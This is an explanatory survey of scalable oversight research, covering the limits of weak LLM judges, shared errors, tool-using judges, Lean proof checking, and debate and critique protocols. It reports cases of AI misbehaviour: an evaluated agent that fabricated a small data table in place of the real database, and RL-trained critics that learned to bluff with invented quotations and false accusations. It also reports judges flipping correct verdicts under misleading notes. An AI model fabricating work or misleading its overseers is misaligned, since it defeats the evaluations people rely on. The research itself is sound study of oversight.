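A weak judge can even rank a better policy below a worse one. Suppose the judge's own answers are the key for a set of yes/no questions, and two policies are both right wherever the judge is right. The better policy gets the lower score because it correctly answers more of the questions the judge got wrong, and each of those answers is marked as an error. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves this and shows a milder version with real models. When Llama-3-70B's answers served as the key for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the ranking of ten leading models changed drastically, although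 the judge was right on 79% of the questions.

The usual remedy is to have experts label a small random sample and use it to correct the judge:

estimate = (judge's average score on many answers) + (average of expert score minus judge score on the small sample).

If the judge accepts 87% of all the answers, and its acceptance rate in the sample is 3 points below the experts', the estimate is 90%. The method is *unbiased*, meaning it gives the right figure on average over repeated samples. But the correction comes from the small sample, so it contains all of that sample's noise. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative.

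Dorner and colleagues worked out how many expert labels such methods can save. Let *b* be the policy's accuracy, *A* the share of answers on which the judge agrees with the experts, and ρ the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' labels. Even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, the saving is at most a fraction ρ² of the expert labels. Their main theorem is that

if 0.5 ≤ *A* ≤ *b*, then ρ² ≤ 0.5.

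A developer who would need 1,000 expert labels without the judge therefore still needs at least 500 with it.

The theorem assumes that the answers are independent random samples from the same source, that every verdict is either right or wrong, and that the expert labels are correct. It covers all unbiased methods that use only the verdicts and labels and don't model how the judge's reliability varies from question to question. For yes/no questions, *A* equals the judge's own accuracy in answering them. With more options, *A* can be higher, because a judge with the wrong answer still correctly rejects a different wrong answer.

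The first of the proof's two parts uses the *Cramér–Rao bound*, a standard limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be with given data. The refined correction reaches this limit, so no other unbiased method can save more labels.

The second part shows that ρ² can't exceed one half, and the reason is fairly intuitive. A judge that accepted everything would agree with the experts on a share *b* of the answers. If *A* is no higher than *b*, the real judge does no better than that, so it must reject at least as many correct answers as wrong ones. A rejection is then at best an even bet. The most useful judge that fits this description catches every error and rejects an equal number of correct answers. If the policy is wrong on a share *w* of answers, that judge has

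ρ² = (1 − 2*w*) / (2(1 − *w*)),

which gets close to one half when *w* is tiny but never reaches it. For a policy that is wrong 10% of the time, it is 0.44.

Most judges fall well short of this. In the worked example, ρ² is about 0.50 for the weaker policy and 0.07 for the stronger one, so using the same judge could save half of the expert labels on the weaker policy but only 7% on the stronger one.

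The same pattern appeared in tests with real models. On MMLU, the possible saving exceeded one half only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Claude was more accurate than GPT-4 there, but when it judged GPT-4, the saving exceeded one half in only 6 of the 57 subjects. Those models are now obsolete, but the theorem holds for any judge that meets its conditions, including a human.

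Thinking can overcome the limit only by making the judge more accurate than the policy. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy, the correction method can save up to three quarters of the labels instead of one half. A judge this accurate is realistic when answers are much easier to check than to produce, but when judging is about as hard as answering, the judge would have to be better than the policy at the task itself.

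A developer may also have reliable limits on the judge's true and false positive rates from earlier tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into the estimate. Knowing the limits could in principle save more labels, since the theorem assumes that the developer has to learn the rates from scratch. But limits measured on an older policy may be wrong for a stronger one, whose errors are harder to catch.

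### Mistakes that judge and policy share

A judge is least likely to catch an error that it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy would explain. Their measure, κ<sub>p</sub>, has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but chance agreement is how often two models would choose the same option if their mistakes were independent. Suppose both models are right on 70% of a set of four-option questions. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right 49% of the time and choose the same wrong option 3% of the time, so they would agree 52% of the time. If they actually agree 76% of the time, halfway from 52% to 100%, κ<sub>p</sub> is 0.5.

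In the study, nine judges graded 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without reference answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

Similar models also tend to be more accurate, which explains part of the effect. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and similarity mattered more for small judges. This is only a correlation, and a judge might favor a familiar style as well as a familiar mistake. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so a developer can't count on newer models to be more independent judges.

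Shared mistakes can make extra thinking look more useful than it is. Suppose a policy is right on 90% of questions, and the judge grades by solving each question itself. With a small thinking budget, the judge solves 60% of all questions but only 20% of those the policy gets wrong. When both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 70% of the time. The judge therefore accepts 56% of the policy's errors (0.8 × 0.7).

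Now a larger budget raises the judge's overall success rate from 60% to 80%, but all of the improvement comes on questions that the policy already gets right. The judge accepts 87% of correct answers instead of 64%, but it still accepts 56% of incorrect ones. Its balanced accuracy rises from 54% to 65%. These figures are invented and deliberately extreme, but a policy and judge that are similar to each other may well find the same questions hard.

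Longer thinking may help a judge notice a case that both it and the policy tend to overlook, but it probably won't correct a false claim that both have learned. A judge from a different model family may not share the blind spot, and in a debate an opposing model could point it out.

A developer can test whether the judge shares the policy's errors by having it answer the questions the policy got wrong, without showing it the policy's answers. If the judge keeps giving the same wrong answers as the policy even as its thinking budget grows, more thinking is unlikely to help it catch those errors.

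## Judges that can look things up and run checks

A judge that doesn't know when a provincial railway station opened may find the date on a local history page within seconds if it can search the web as well as think. The information limit no longer applies, because the search brings in new information. If the judge can reach the information it needs, a knowledge-bound error becomes a reasoning-bound one, because the judge still has to choose search terms, find the right page and decide whether to believe it.

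Running code can help a judge even when it provides no new information. A judge that uses Python to add up the squares from 1 to 100 could have worked out the sum itself, but using code avoids arithmetic mistakes. Querying a database that the policy was supposed to update does give the judge new information, because it can't tell what the database now contains from its training or the policy's answer.

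### One verdict, step by step

Suppose the policy answers that the station opened on 14 March 1887, a Monday, and closed on 2 May 1964, when it was 77 years old. A judge with a search tool and Python could split this answer into four claims, look up the two dates, and calculate the weekday and the age. If a history page gives 14 March but an old timetable starts on 21 March, the judge has to weigh the two sources. It then has to combine its four findings into a single verdict.

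The published transcripts from *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) include a failure at each of these steps. The researchers ran judges about 70,000 times on records of work by AI agents. The judges could inspect the results of that work or search the web. In many runs, the researchers added a note to the judge's prompt claiming that an expert had already found the work complete or incomplete.

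A judge may check the wrong claims. One task required a script with three distinct, non-empty macros, which are stored sequences of keystrokes. The judge confirmed that the script met all the stated requirements and produced exactly the right output. It then added a requirement that the macros be "meaningful" and marked the script down for failing it. If a judge omits a real requirement, the mistake may be harder to notice, since the judge has no reason to look for evidence about that requirement.

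A judge's search can also fail to find the evidence it needs. One agent claimed the film director Ari Aster had included *Fanny and Alexander* in a published list of favourites, but the website blocked the judge from opening the list. After 40 tool calls, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the answer. In another run, the judge received a note that the work was incomplete, which was correct in this case. It then found an archived copy of the list and saw that the film wasn't on it.

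Judges may weigh the same evidence differently. An agent described a Chinese fiddle in the Metropolitan Museum as a huqin, while the museum calls it an erhu, which is one member of the huqin family. One run accepted this as close enough and another rejected it as wrong, although both had found the same museum record and encyclopedia article.

In one database task, the agent had to add 200 customer records. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and correct. But the prompt contained a false note that the agent had failed, so the judge wrote that it would "defer to the expert's judgment" and marked the work as failed.

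### Small judges trained to run code

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, used about 26,000 examples to train judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters to write and run Python before choosing between answers. A judge earned full reward only if its verdict was right, its code ran without errors and it made no more than three tool calls. On safety and general helpfulness questions, it also had to avoid using tools to earn full reward, so that it would learn when code was unnecessary.

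One test question asked for a letter written entirely in capitals with at least 40 uses of the letter O. An ordinary Qwen3-8B judge counted 23 in one answer and 20 in the other, and preferred the answer with 20 because it supposedly had more Os. The trained judge counted with Python and found 58 and 60. It also found that the second answer wasn't all in capitals, so it correctly chose the first.

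The table shows results on PPE Correctness, the test on which voting had barely helped DeepSeek-GRM-27B. RRM-32B is a larger judge that reasons only in text and was trained on 420,000 examples. None of the judges had a reference answer.

| Type of question | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with Python, no extra training | Trained 8B judge with Python | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.8% | 72.0% | 76.6% | 80.5% |
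| Mathematics | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.3% | 56.0% | 58.5% | 68.4% |
| Programming | 57.8% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 72.8% |
| Following precise instructions | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% | 60.2% |
| Average | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% | 75.3% |

Giving the untrained judge Python barely changed its average score. After training, the small judge matched RRM-32B, a judge four times its size, but only because it was much better at checking precise instructions, where it could use code to count words or letters. On the other four types of question, RRM-32B was 4.5 points better on average. Its lead was largest in science, where knowledge matters more and running code helps less.

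The trained 4-billion-parameter judge scored slightly higher overall, at 76.3%. Its science score rose from 35.0% to 61.7%, but since guessing would give 50%, some of that gain probably came from learning to give usable verdicts. Training limited its output to 8,192 tokens, which take about as much computation as 1,000 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter judge. A 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons at length often writes more than 1,000 tokens, so the small judge probably didn't need extra computation to keep up here.

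Some of the improvement came from the training rather than from running Python. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues repeated the training on the same examples with code execution switched off. The resulting judges were consistently worse on reasoning and instruction-following questions, though slightly better on chat and safety questions.

Python also helped the trained 8-billion-parameter judge beat Claude Opus 4, a leading model of 2025, at choosing the best of several answers in mathematics, where the judge scored 84.1 and Claude 74.9. On factual questions, the judge scored only 64.8, against 82.7 for Claude. It could run code but not search the web, so for facts it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

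### Checking claims on the web

Brown and colleagues gave four judges web search and asked them to assess 156 answers to research questions. Without a note in the prompt, each judged 69% to 72% of the answers correctly. The judges included Claude Opus 4.7, whose size Anthropic hasn't published, and GPT-OSS-120B, a less capable model that uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token.

Every judge in the study had tools, so we can't tell whether search narrowed the range by making up for some judges' lack of knowledge. Which judge did better also depended on the task. Opus was right on 74% of the database tasks and GPT-OSS-120B on 55%, but on tasks carried out in a computer terminal, Opus was right on 63% and GPT-OSS-120B on 83%. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5 mini is better evidence that search makes extra thinking worthwhile, although that model was answering questions rather than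 grading answers.

Search also exposes the judge to other people's mistakes. A web page may repeat the same false date as the policy, perhaps because both took it from the same source. In that case, finding five pages with that date would be little more evidence than finding one.

### When a note outweighs the evidence

A judge's prompt often contains someone else's opinion, such as a reviewer's comment or the result of a cheaper first check. Brown and colleagues tested what happens when that opinion is wrong. The judges first assessed each piece of work three times, and the majority verdict counted. They then assessed it three more times with an added note claiming that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. The work covered databases, files, web research, terminal tasks and software repairs. The right verdicts came from automatic checks or other labels independent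 of the judge.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts that the note overturned | Accuracy if only misleading notes are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 50.5% |

The judge that was most accurate without notes was the least accurate with them. Sonnet may have been more stable than the others partly because it had produced the terminal work and software repairs, which made up more than 60% of the items. A much weaker note, whose writer admitted to only skimming the work, still overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

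Opus and Sonnet changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they took more turns (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B changed them less often in longer runs (−0.12 and −0.27). These correlations don't establish that extra tool calls do harm, because the researchers didn't assign different numbers of turns to the judges. A conflict between the note and the evidence may lead a judge to keep investigating, and difficult work may lead to both longer investigations and more errors.

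In one case, a longer search clearly would have helped. An agent was supposed to analyse a company database with about 240,000 current salaries, but it made up a table of 12 employees and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, found the real data and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When given a note that the work was complete, the judge stopped after 11 calls and gave a score of 95.

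Such cases were a minority, however. Three human annotators examined 97 of the overturned verdicts. By majority vote, they found that the judge had investigated too little in 18% of them and invented evidence or requirements in 9%. In the other 73%, it had reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. More searches would do little to prevent these errors, because the judge already had the evidence it needed.

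A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts worked better. In a separate comparison, it reduced the share of correct verdicts that Sonnet abandoned from 18% to 5%. But it also reduced the share of Sonnet's wrong verdicts that a correct note fixed, from 30% to 12%. A developer who can keep other people's verdicts out of the prompt avoids the harmful changes but loses these corrections.

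### Formal proofs

In mathematics, proofs can be checked in a way that hardly depends on the judge's own ability. People or models can write a theorem and its proof as code in a programming language called Lean. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. This check requires no knowledge of the subject and no ability to find the proof, and a confident tone or an expert's note can't change the result. A person can use it to confirm a model's proof even if they couldn't follow the proof and don't trust the model. The method only works for claims that follow from precise definitions.

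On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which provided a large test of this approach. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the collection has 372 groups of related results and came from about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. An average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a *formalisation*, a version in Lean that a computer can check.

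Readers had to check the rest. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about the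 proofs without a Lean version.

Even a complete Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, which may not be the one its author meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 and will accept a proof that some natural number equals itself minus one. The proof is valid, but a reader who takes the statement in its ordinary sense will believe something false. Someone still has to decide whether the formal statement and its definitions express the original problem. This usually takes far less work than checking the whole proof, but it has to be done without a reference answer and may require an expert.

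The Lean proof may also differ from the written one. In September, OpenAI released both for its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares them and finds that they split up a key expression differently and that the Lean version doesn't use a published result that the written version relies on. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a study of the mismatch, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check supports the theorem but not the written argument, which mathematicians would read to understand why the theorem is true.

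Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new, important or properly credited. After an earlier OpenAI release, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A judge has to know the literature or search it to catch this.

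## Help from the stronger model: critiques and debate

When Qwen2.5-72B accepted GPT-4o's answer of 25/36 to the problem about prime numbers, it overlooked the case in which both people pick 2. A critic could have pointed this out in one sentence, and the judge could have confirmed it almost at once. A strong model can help a weak judge in this way by finding the flaw or the evidence, which is the hard part, so that the judge can use its thinking budget to check it.

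The helper may be wrong or dishonest. A developer who doubts the policy's answers has little reason to trust its advice about them.

### Critique, consultancy and debate

The simplest form of help is a *critique*. After the policy answers the question, a *critic*, often a second copy of the policy, either objects to the answer or agrees with it. The judge reads everything and gives its verdict. A specific objection, such as "line 31 divides by zero when *x* is 2", is easy to check. A vague objection helps the judge little, and agreement shows only that the critic found nothing wrong.

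In *consultancy*, one model, the consultant, argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as this judge. The judge hears only one side, and the consultant chooses what to bring up. In earlier experiments with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Researchers often make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, but in *open consultancy* it argues for whichever answer it prefers.

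In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two equally capable models debate before a judge. Each model states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. Only one can win, so training the models to win should teach each to expose the other's false claims. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show where this holds.

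*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One model writes the change, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step to show the value is right. The second disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. The judge can settle this by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

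### What a limited judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require, to work out how much debate could add to a judge's abilities. Their judge is an algorithm *H* that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. The debaters, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move.

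| Help for the judge | When the answer is "yes" | Problems the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H* accepts the question | P |
| One proof *x* from Alice | Some *x* makes *H* accept | NP |
| A statement *x* from Alice and a reply *y* from Bob | Some *x* makes *H* accept whatever *y* Bob gives | Σ<sub>2</sub>P |
| A debate whose length can grow polynomially with the question | Alice can win whatever Bob replies | PSPACE |

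NP contains the yes/no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time judge can check. For example, the number 83 is a proof that 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90, because the judge can divide 8,051 by 83 and see that there is no remainder.

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe it is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved this. One PSPACE problem is counting the primes in a very large range. Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026 primes up to 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million), which is one too many. She must then give the count for each half of the range. If the two counts add up to her false total, at least one of them is false too. Bob names a half with a false count, Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and so on. After 20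 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

For a range up to 10<sup>100</sup>, the debate takes about 330 splits. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 10<sup>50</sup> steps, so the judge could not do the count alone with any realistic amount of thinking. With the debate, the judge only has to do some addition and test one number.

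Irving and colleagues present these results as analogies, since no real model can solve every problem in PSPACE and human judges make mistakes. Debate also can't settle a question of fact unless the judge can confirm some of the evidence. Their example is the result of a coin flip that nobody reveals. Similarly, debate couldn't settle whether the railway station opened on 14 or 21 March if neither model could show the judge a source.

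Their own experiment avoided this problem by letting the debaters reveal only true evidence. The judge was an image classifier that saw just six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob can expose Alice's false count because he has unlimited computing power. Suppose instead that his computing power is limited, and that Alice divides a false claim into a thousand subclaims. If finding the false subclaim is as hard as factoring a number with hundreds of digits, Bob may know that the conclusion is wrong but not which subclaim to attack. Alice may not know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

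*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. It gives protocols in which the model arguing for the correct answer should do better than its opponent even with limited computation. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. For the change to the program, this would mean documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debate then loses much of its appeal, which was that the judge could settle a large question by examining a small part of it.

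Prover–estimator debate keeps the short debates but gives the two models different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach a question that the judge can answer.

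Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If Alice's code has a flaw that neither of them can locate, he can assign low probabilities to her claims, and she won't be able to show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

But Bob can also cast doubt on good arguments. Suppose Alice's argument works only if 100 independent subclaims are all true. If each subclaim is 99.9% likely to be true, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%, but if each is 99% likely, that falls to 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to have a *stable* argument, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't greatly affect its conclusion. A case for the code that rests on many overlapping tests is more likely to be stable than a long chain of essential steps.

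The protocol rejects a correct claim if all the arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. A dishonest Alice still loses on average, and Bob needs computation comparable to hers. The guarantee also assumes that the problem divides into subproblems an honest Alice can solve, and that the judge answers the final small questions correctly. The main results cover problems where both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that can be checked efficiently, a narrower class than PSPACE. The first version of the main theorem had an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

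### Debate in practice in 2024

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate with existing models that had no special training for it. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and every question had two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma-7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. For comparison, the judges also answered the questions without help.

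In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. They quoted passages from it, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were real. Every judge except Gemma-7B was more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy or without help. But all of them did better still when they read the article themselves, so debate was a useful way to pass on some of the missing evidence.

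The results were mixed when nothing was hidden from the judge. On five text-only tasks covering mathematics, logic and general knowledge, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate than without help. Debate made no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemma-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma-7B was too weak to benefit much from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debaters no more capable than itself. Debate gave no clear benefit on the ninth task, which had questions about images.

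Debate did better than consultancy overall, but consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In a more revealing test, the models chose which answer to defend. In this open version of consultancy, the judges accepted the consultant's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more right ones.

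All of these models are now obsolete. Newer ones gain more from debate in some settings, but not in all.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a way to predict whether debate will help. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the answer must match a grid exactly. The policy first wrote and defended its own answer. A second copy of the same model acted as the critic and was free to agree or disagree. They compared this with consultancy, in which the policy defended its answer without a critic.

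The table gives the change in macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. It also shows how often judges did some checking of their own in a sample of correct verdicts.

| Task | Policy and critic (solve rate) | Judge (solve rate) | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
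| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, since it is nearly the same in the first and fourth pairs. The possibility that checking is easier than solving doesn't explain it either, because every policy was better at checking answers than at producing them.

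Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critique helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treats the critic's statement as a claim to check. In the last two pairs, the critics were no better than the judges, and the judges often just summarised what they had read. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show how much each matters. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

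Where debate helped, it reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct answers they rejected stayed roughly the same. A useful critic could give an input on which a program failed, or show that the policy's rule for a puzzle didn't fit the grid. The judges' scores came within 3 points of the critic's. That is encouraging when the critic is honest. But no one had trained these critics to win, so the experiment doesn't show how judges would cope with a critic that had learned to mislead them.

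Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Where debate helped, adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged and made no measurable difference to the score. A developer who only wants a verdict could therefore ask for one critique and skip the later rounds. A second consultant, working independently, did not help as a critic did. It made no clear difference to Qwen3.5-35B's verdicts on code and lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 5.6 points.

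The researchers also had the 122-billion-parameter model, which had acted as the policy and critic, judge the same code debates in place of the 35-billion-parameter model.

| What the judge saw | Score of 35B judge | Score of 122B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.1 | 80.1 |
| Answer and the policy's defence | 69.2 | 80.5 |
| Answer and the critic's first statement | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 83.7 |

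A single critique erased the difference between the two judges. The smaller judge even did better with a critique than the larger one did without one. The critic was the larger model, so using the small judge didn't necessarily save computation overall. But a developer who trusts only the small model may prefer to have it give the verdict and use the large one only for critiques.

These tests also depend on a reliable answer key. In earlier experiments on another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, judges accepted 90% of supposedly wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to faults in the benchmark. In one task, the instructions implied that a series from 1 to 10 January should have ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, the judge accepted them, and the test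 marked them as wrong. An automated review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, though some were minor.

### Judges debating with one another

Laddha and colleagues found that debate lowered accuracy, but they tested a different arrangement. Three small judges first gave separate verdicts on the same answer. They then criticised one another's verdicts and could revise their own, for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided.

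The best group, three copies of Qwen3-4B, was right 87.04% of the time, compared with 87.81% for one copy alone. Three copies of Phi-4-mini scored 0.69 points lower than one copy. The best group of different models reached 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member.

None of these judges had a stronger model to learn from. They also had the reference answer, which already gave them much of the information a critic could have supplied. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of correct or incorrect gives judges little to discuss, and that a confident but mistaken judge can talk another out of a correct verdict. Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from a critic that was no better than the judge.

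Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found something similar when groups of judges discussed a debate they had read. In groups of copies of the same model, a judge who was the only one with the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it, even though the judges who were right had reported more confidence. In mixed groups, lone judges corrected a wrong answer more often than they gave up a right one.

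The study also tested single judges on debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Most of the other models did not improve by an amount comparable to the human judges' gain. The questions were factual, so judges often could not easily check the competing claims.

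A less adversarial format than debate may suit the weakest judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step and tried to reach a consensus. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered two stronger judges' accuracy by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison covers only one pair of models. Seeking consensus also doesn't protect against a mistake both models share, because they have no disagreement about it to work through.

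### Debate and the judge's own thinking

Debate seems to help the judge find possible flaws, while thinking helps it work out whether each objection is right. If so, extra thinking should help most when an objection takes some work to check. A critic adds little when the judge would have found the flaw on its own.

Debate experiments give only indirect evidence on whether extra thinking helps a weaker judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason before their verdict either made no significant difference to their accuracy or lowered it. They suspected that the weaker judges followed their own reasoning and disregarded better arguments from the debaters. Those judges predate models trained to reason at length, so the result may not hold for current models.

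Elasky and colleagues found that asking a judge to do its own checking can make its verdicts worse. Their original instructions told the judge to work through an example and to be suspicious of the policy's defence. In some debates, Qwen3.5-35B invented a counterexample, made an arithmetic mistake in it, and rejected an answer that both debaters considered correct. Removing these instructions raised Qwen's score in consultancy from 69.2 to 77.4 but barely changed its score in debate. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because it gave more verdicts in a format that the researchers' software couldn't read. The instructions changed how the judges worked, but the researchers didn't vary the thinking budget.

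In the closest test, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In one set of runs, they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's verdicts stayed accurate longest when it saw the solution, a critique and a rebuttal, for less time without the rebuttal, and for the least time with only the solution. The trained model's own accuracy followed the same order.

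When the weakened judge also saw a rebuttal, the policy it trained was almost as accurate as one trained by the normal judge with only a critique. More debate therefore partly made up for less thinking, but it didn't make thinking unnecessary, since the weakened judge was much less reliable than the normal one when both saw only a critique. In preliminary tests, adding a rebuttal didn't help the normal judge.

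The weakened judge may have needed the rebuttal because the critic had learned to bluff. The critic made up quotations and falsely accused the policy of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. The rebuttal let the policy respond. Elasky and colleagues' critics had no such training, which may be why rebuttals added nothing in their experiment.

None of these experiments cleanly separates the effect of debate from the effect of the judge's thinking budget. In the mathematics experiment, the judge's reasoning was either on or off, the limit on its reply changed at the same time, and the policy was learning throughout. A cleaner test would have one judge evaluate a fixed set of answers at several thinking budgets, with and without a critique at each budget.

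A compute-matched comparison would also have to count the critic's computation. A critic with 100 billion active parameters that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 300, including any hidden reasoning, uses as much computation as a 10-billion-parameter judge does on 13,000 tokens. The judge without a critique would therefore get to process 13,000 extra tokens.

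## Splitting one hard evaluation into many easy ones

A critic helps by pointing the judge to the one line that may be wrong. A developer who has no critic, or doesn't trust the one available, can have the judge check every line instead. If a hard evaluation divides into pieces that a weak judge usually gets right, a weak judge that does enough thinking might match a strong one without help from a more capable model.

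### The arithmetic of many small checks

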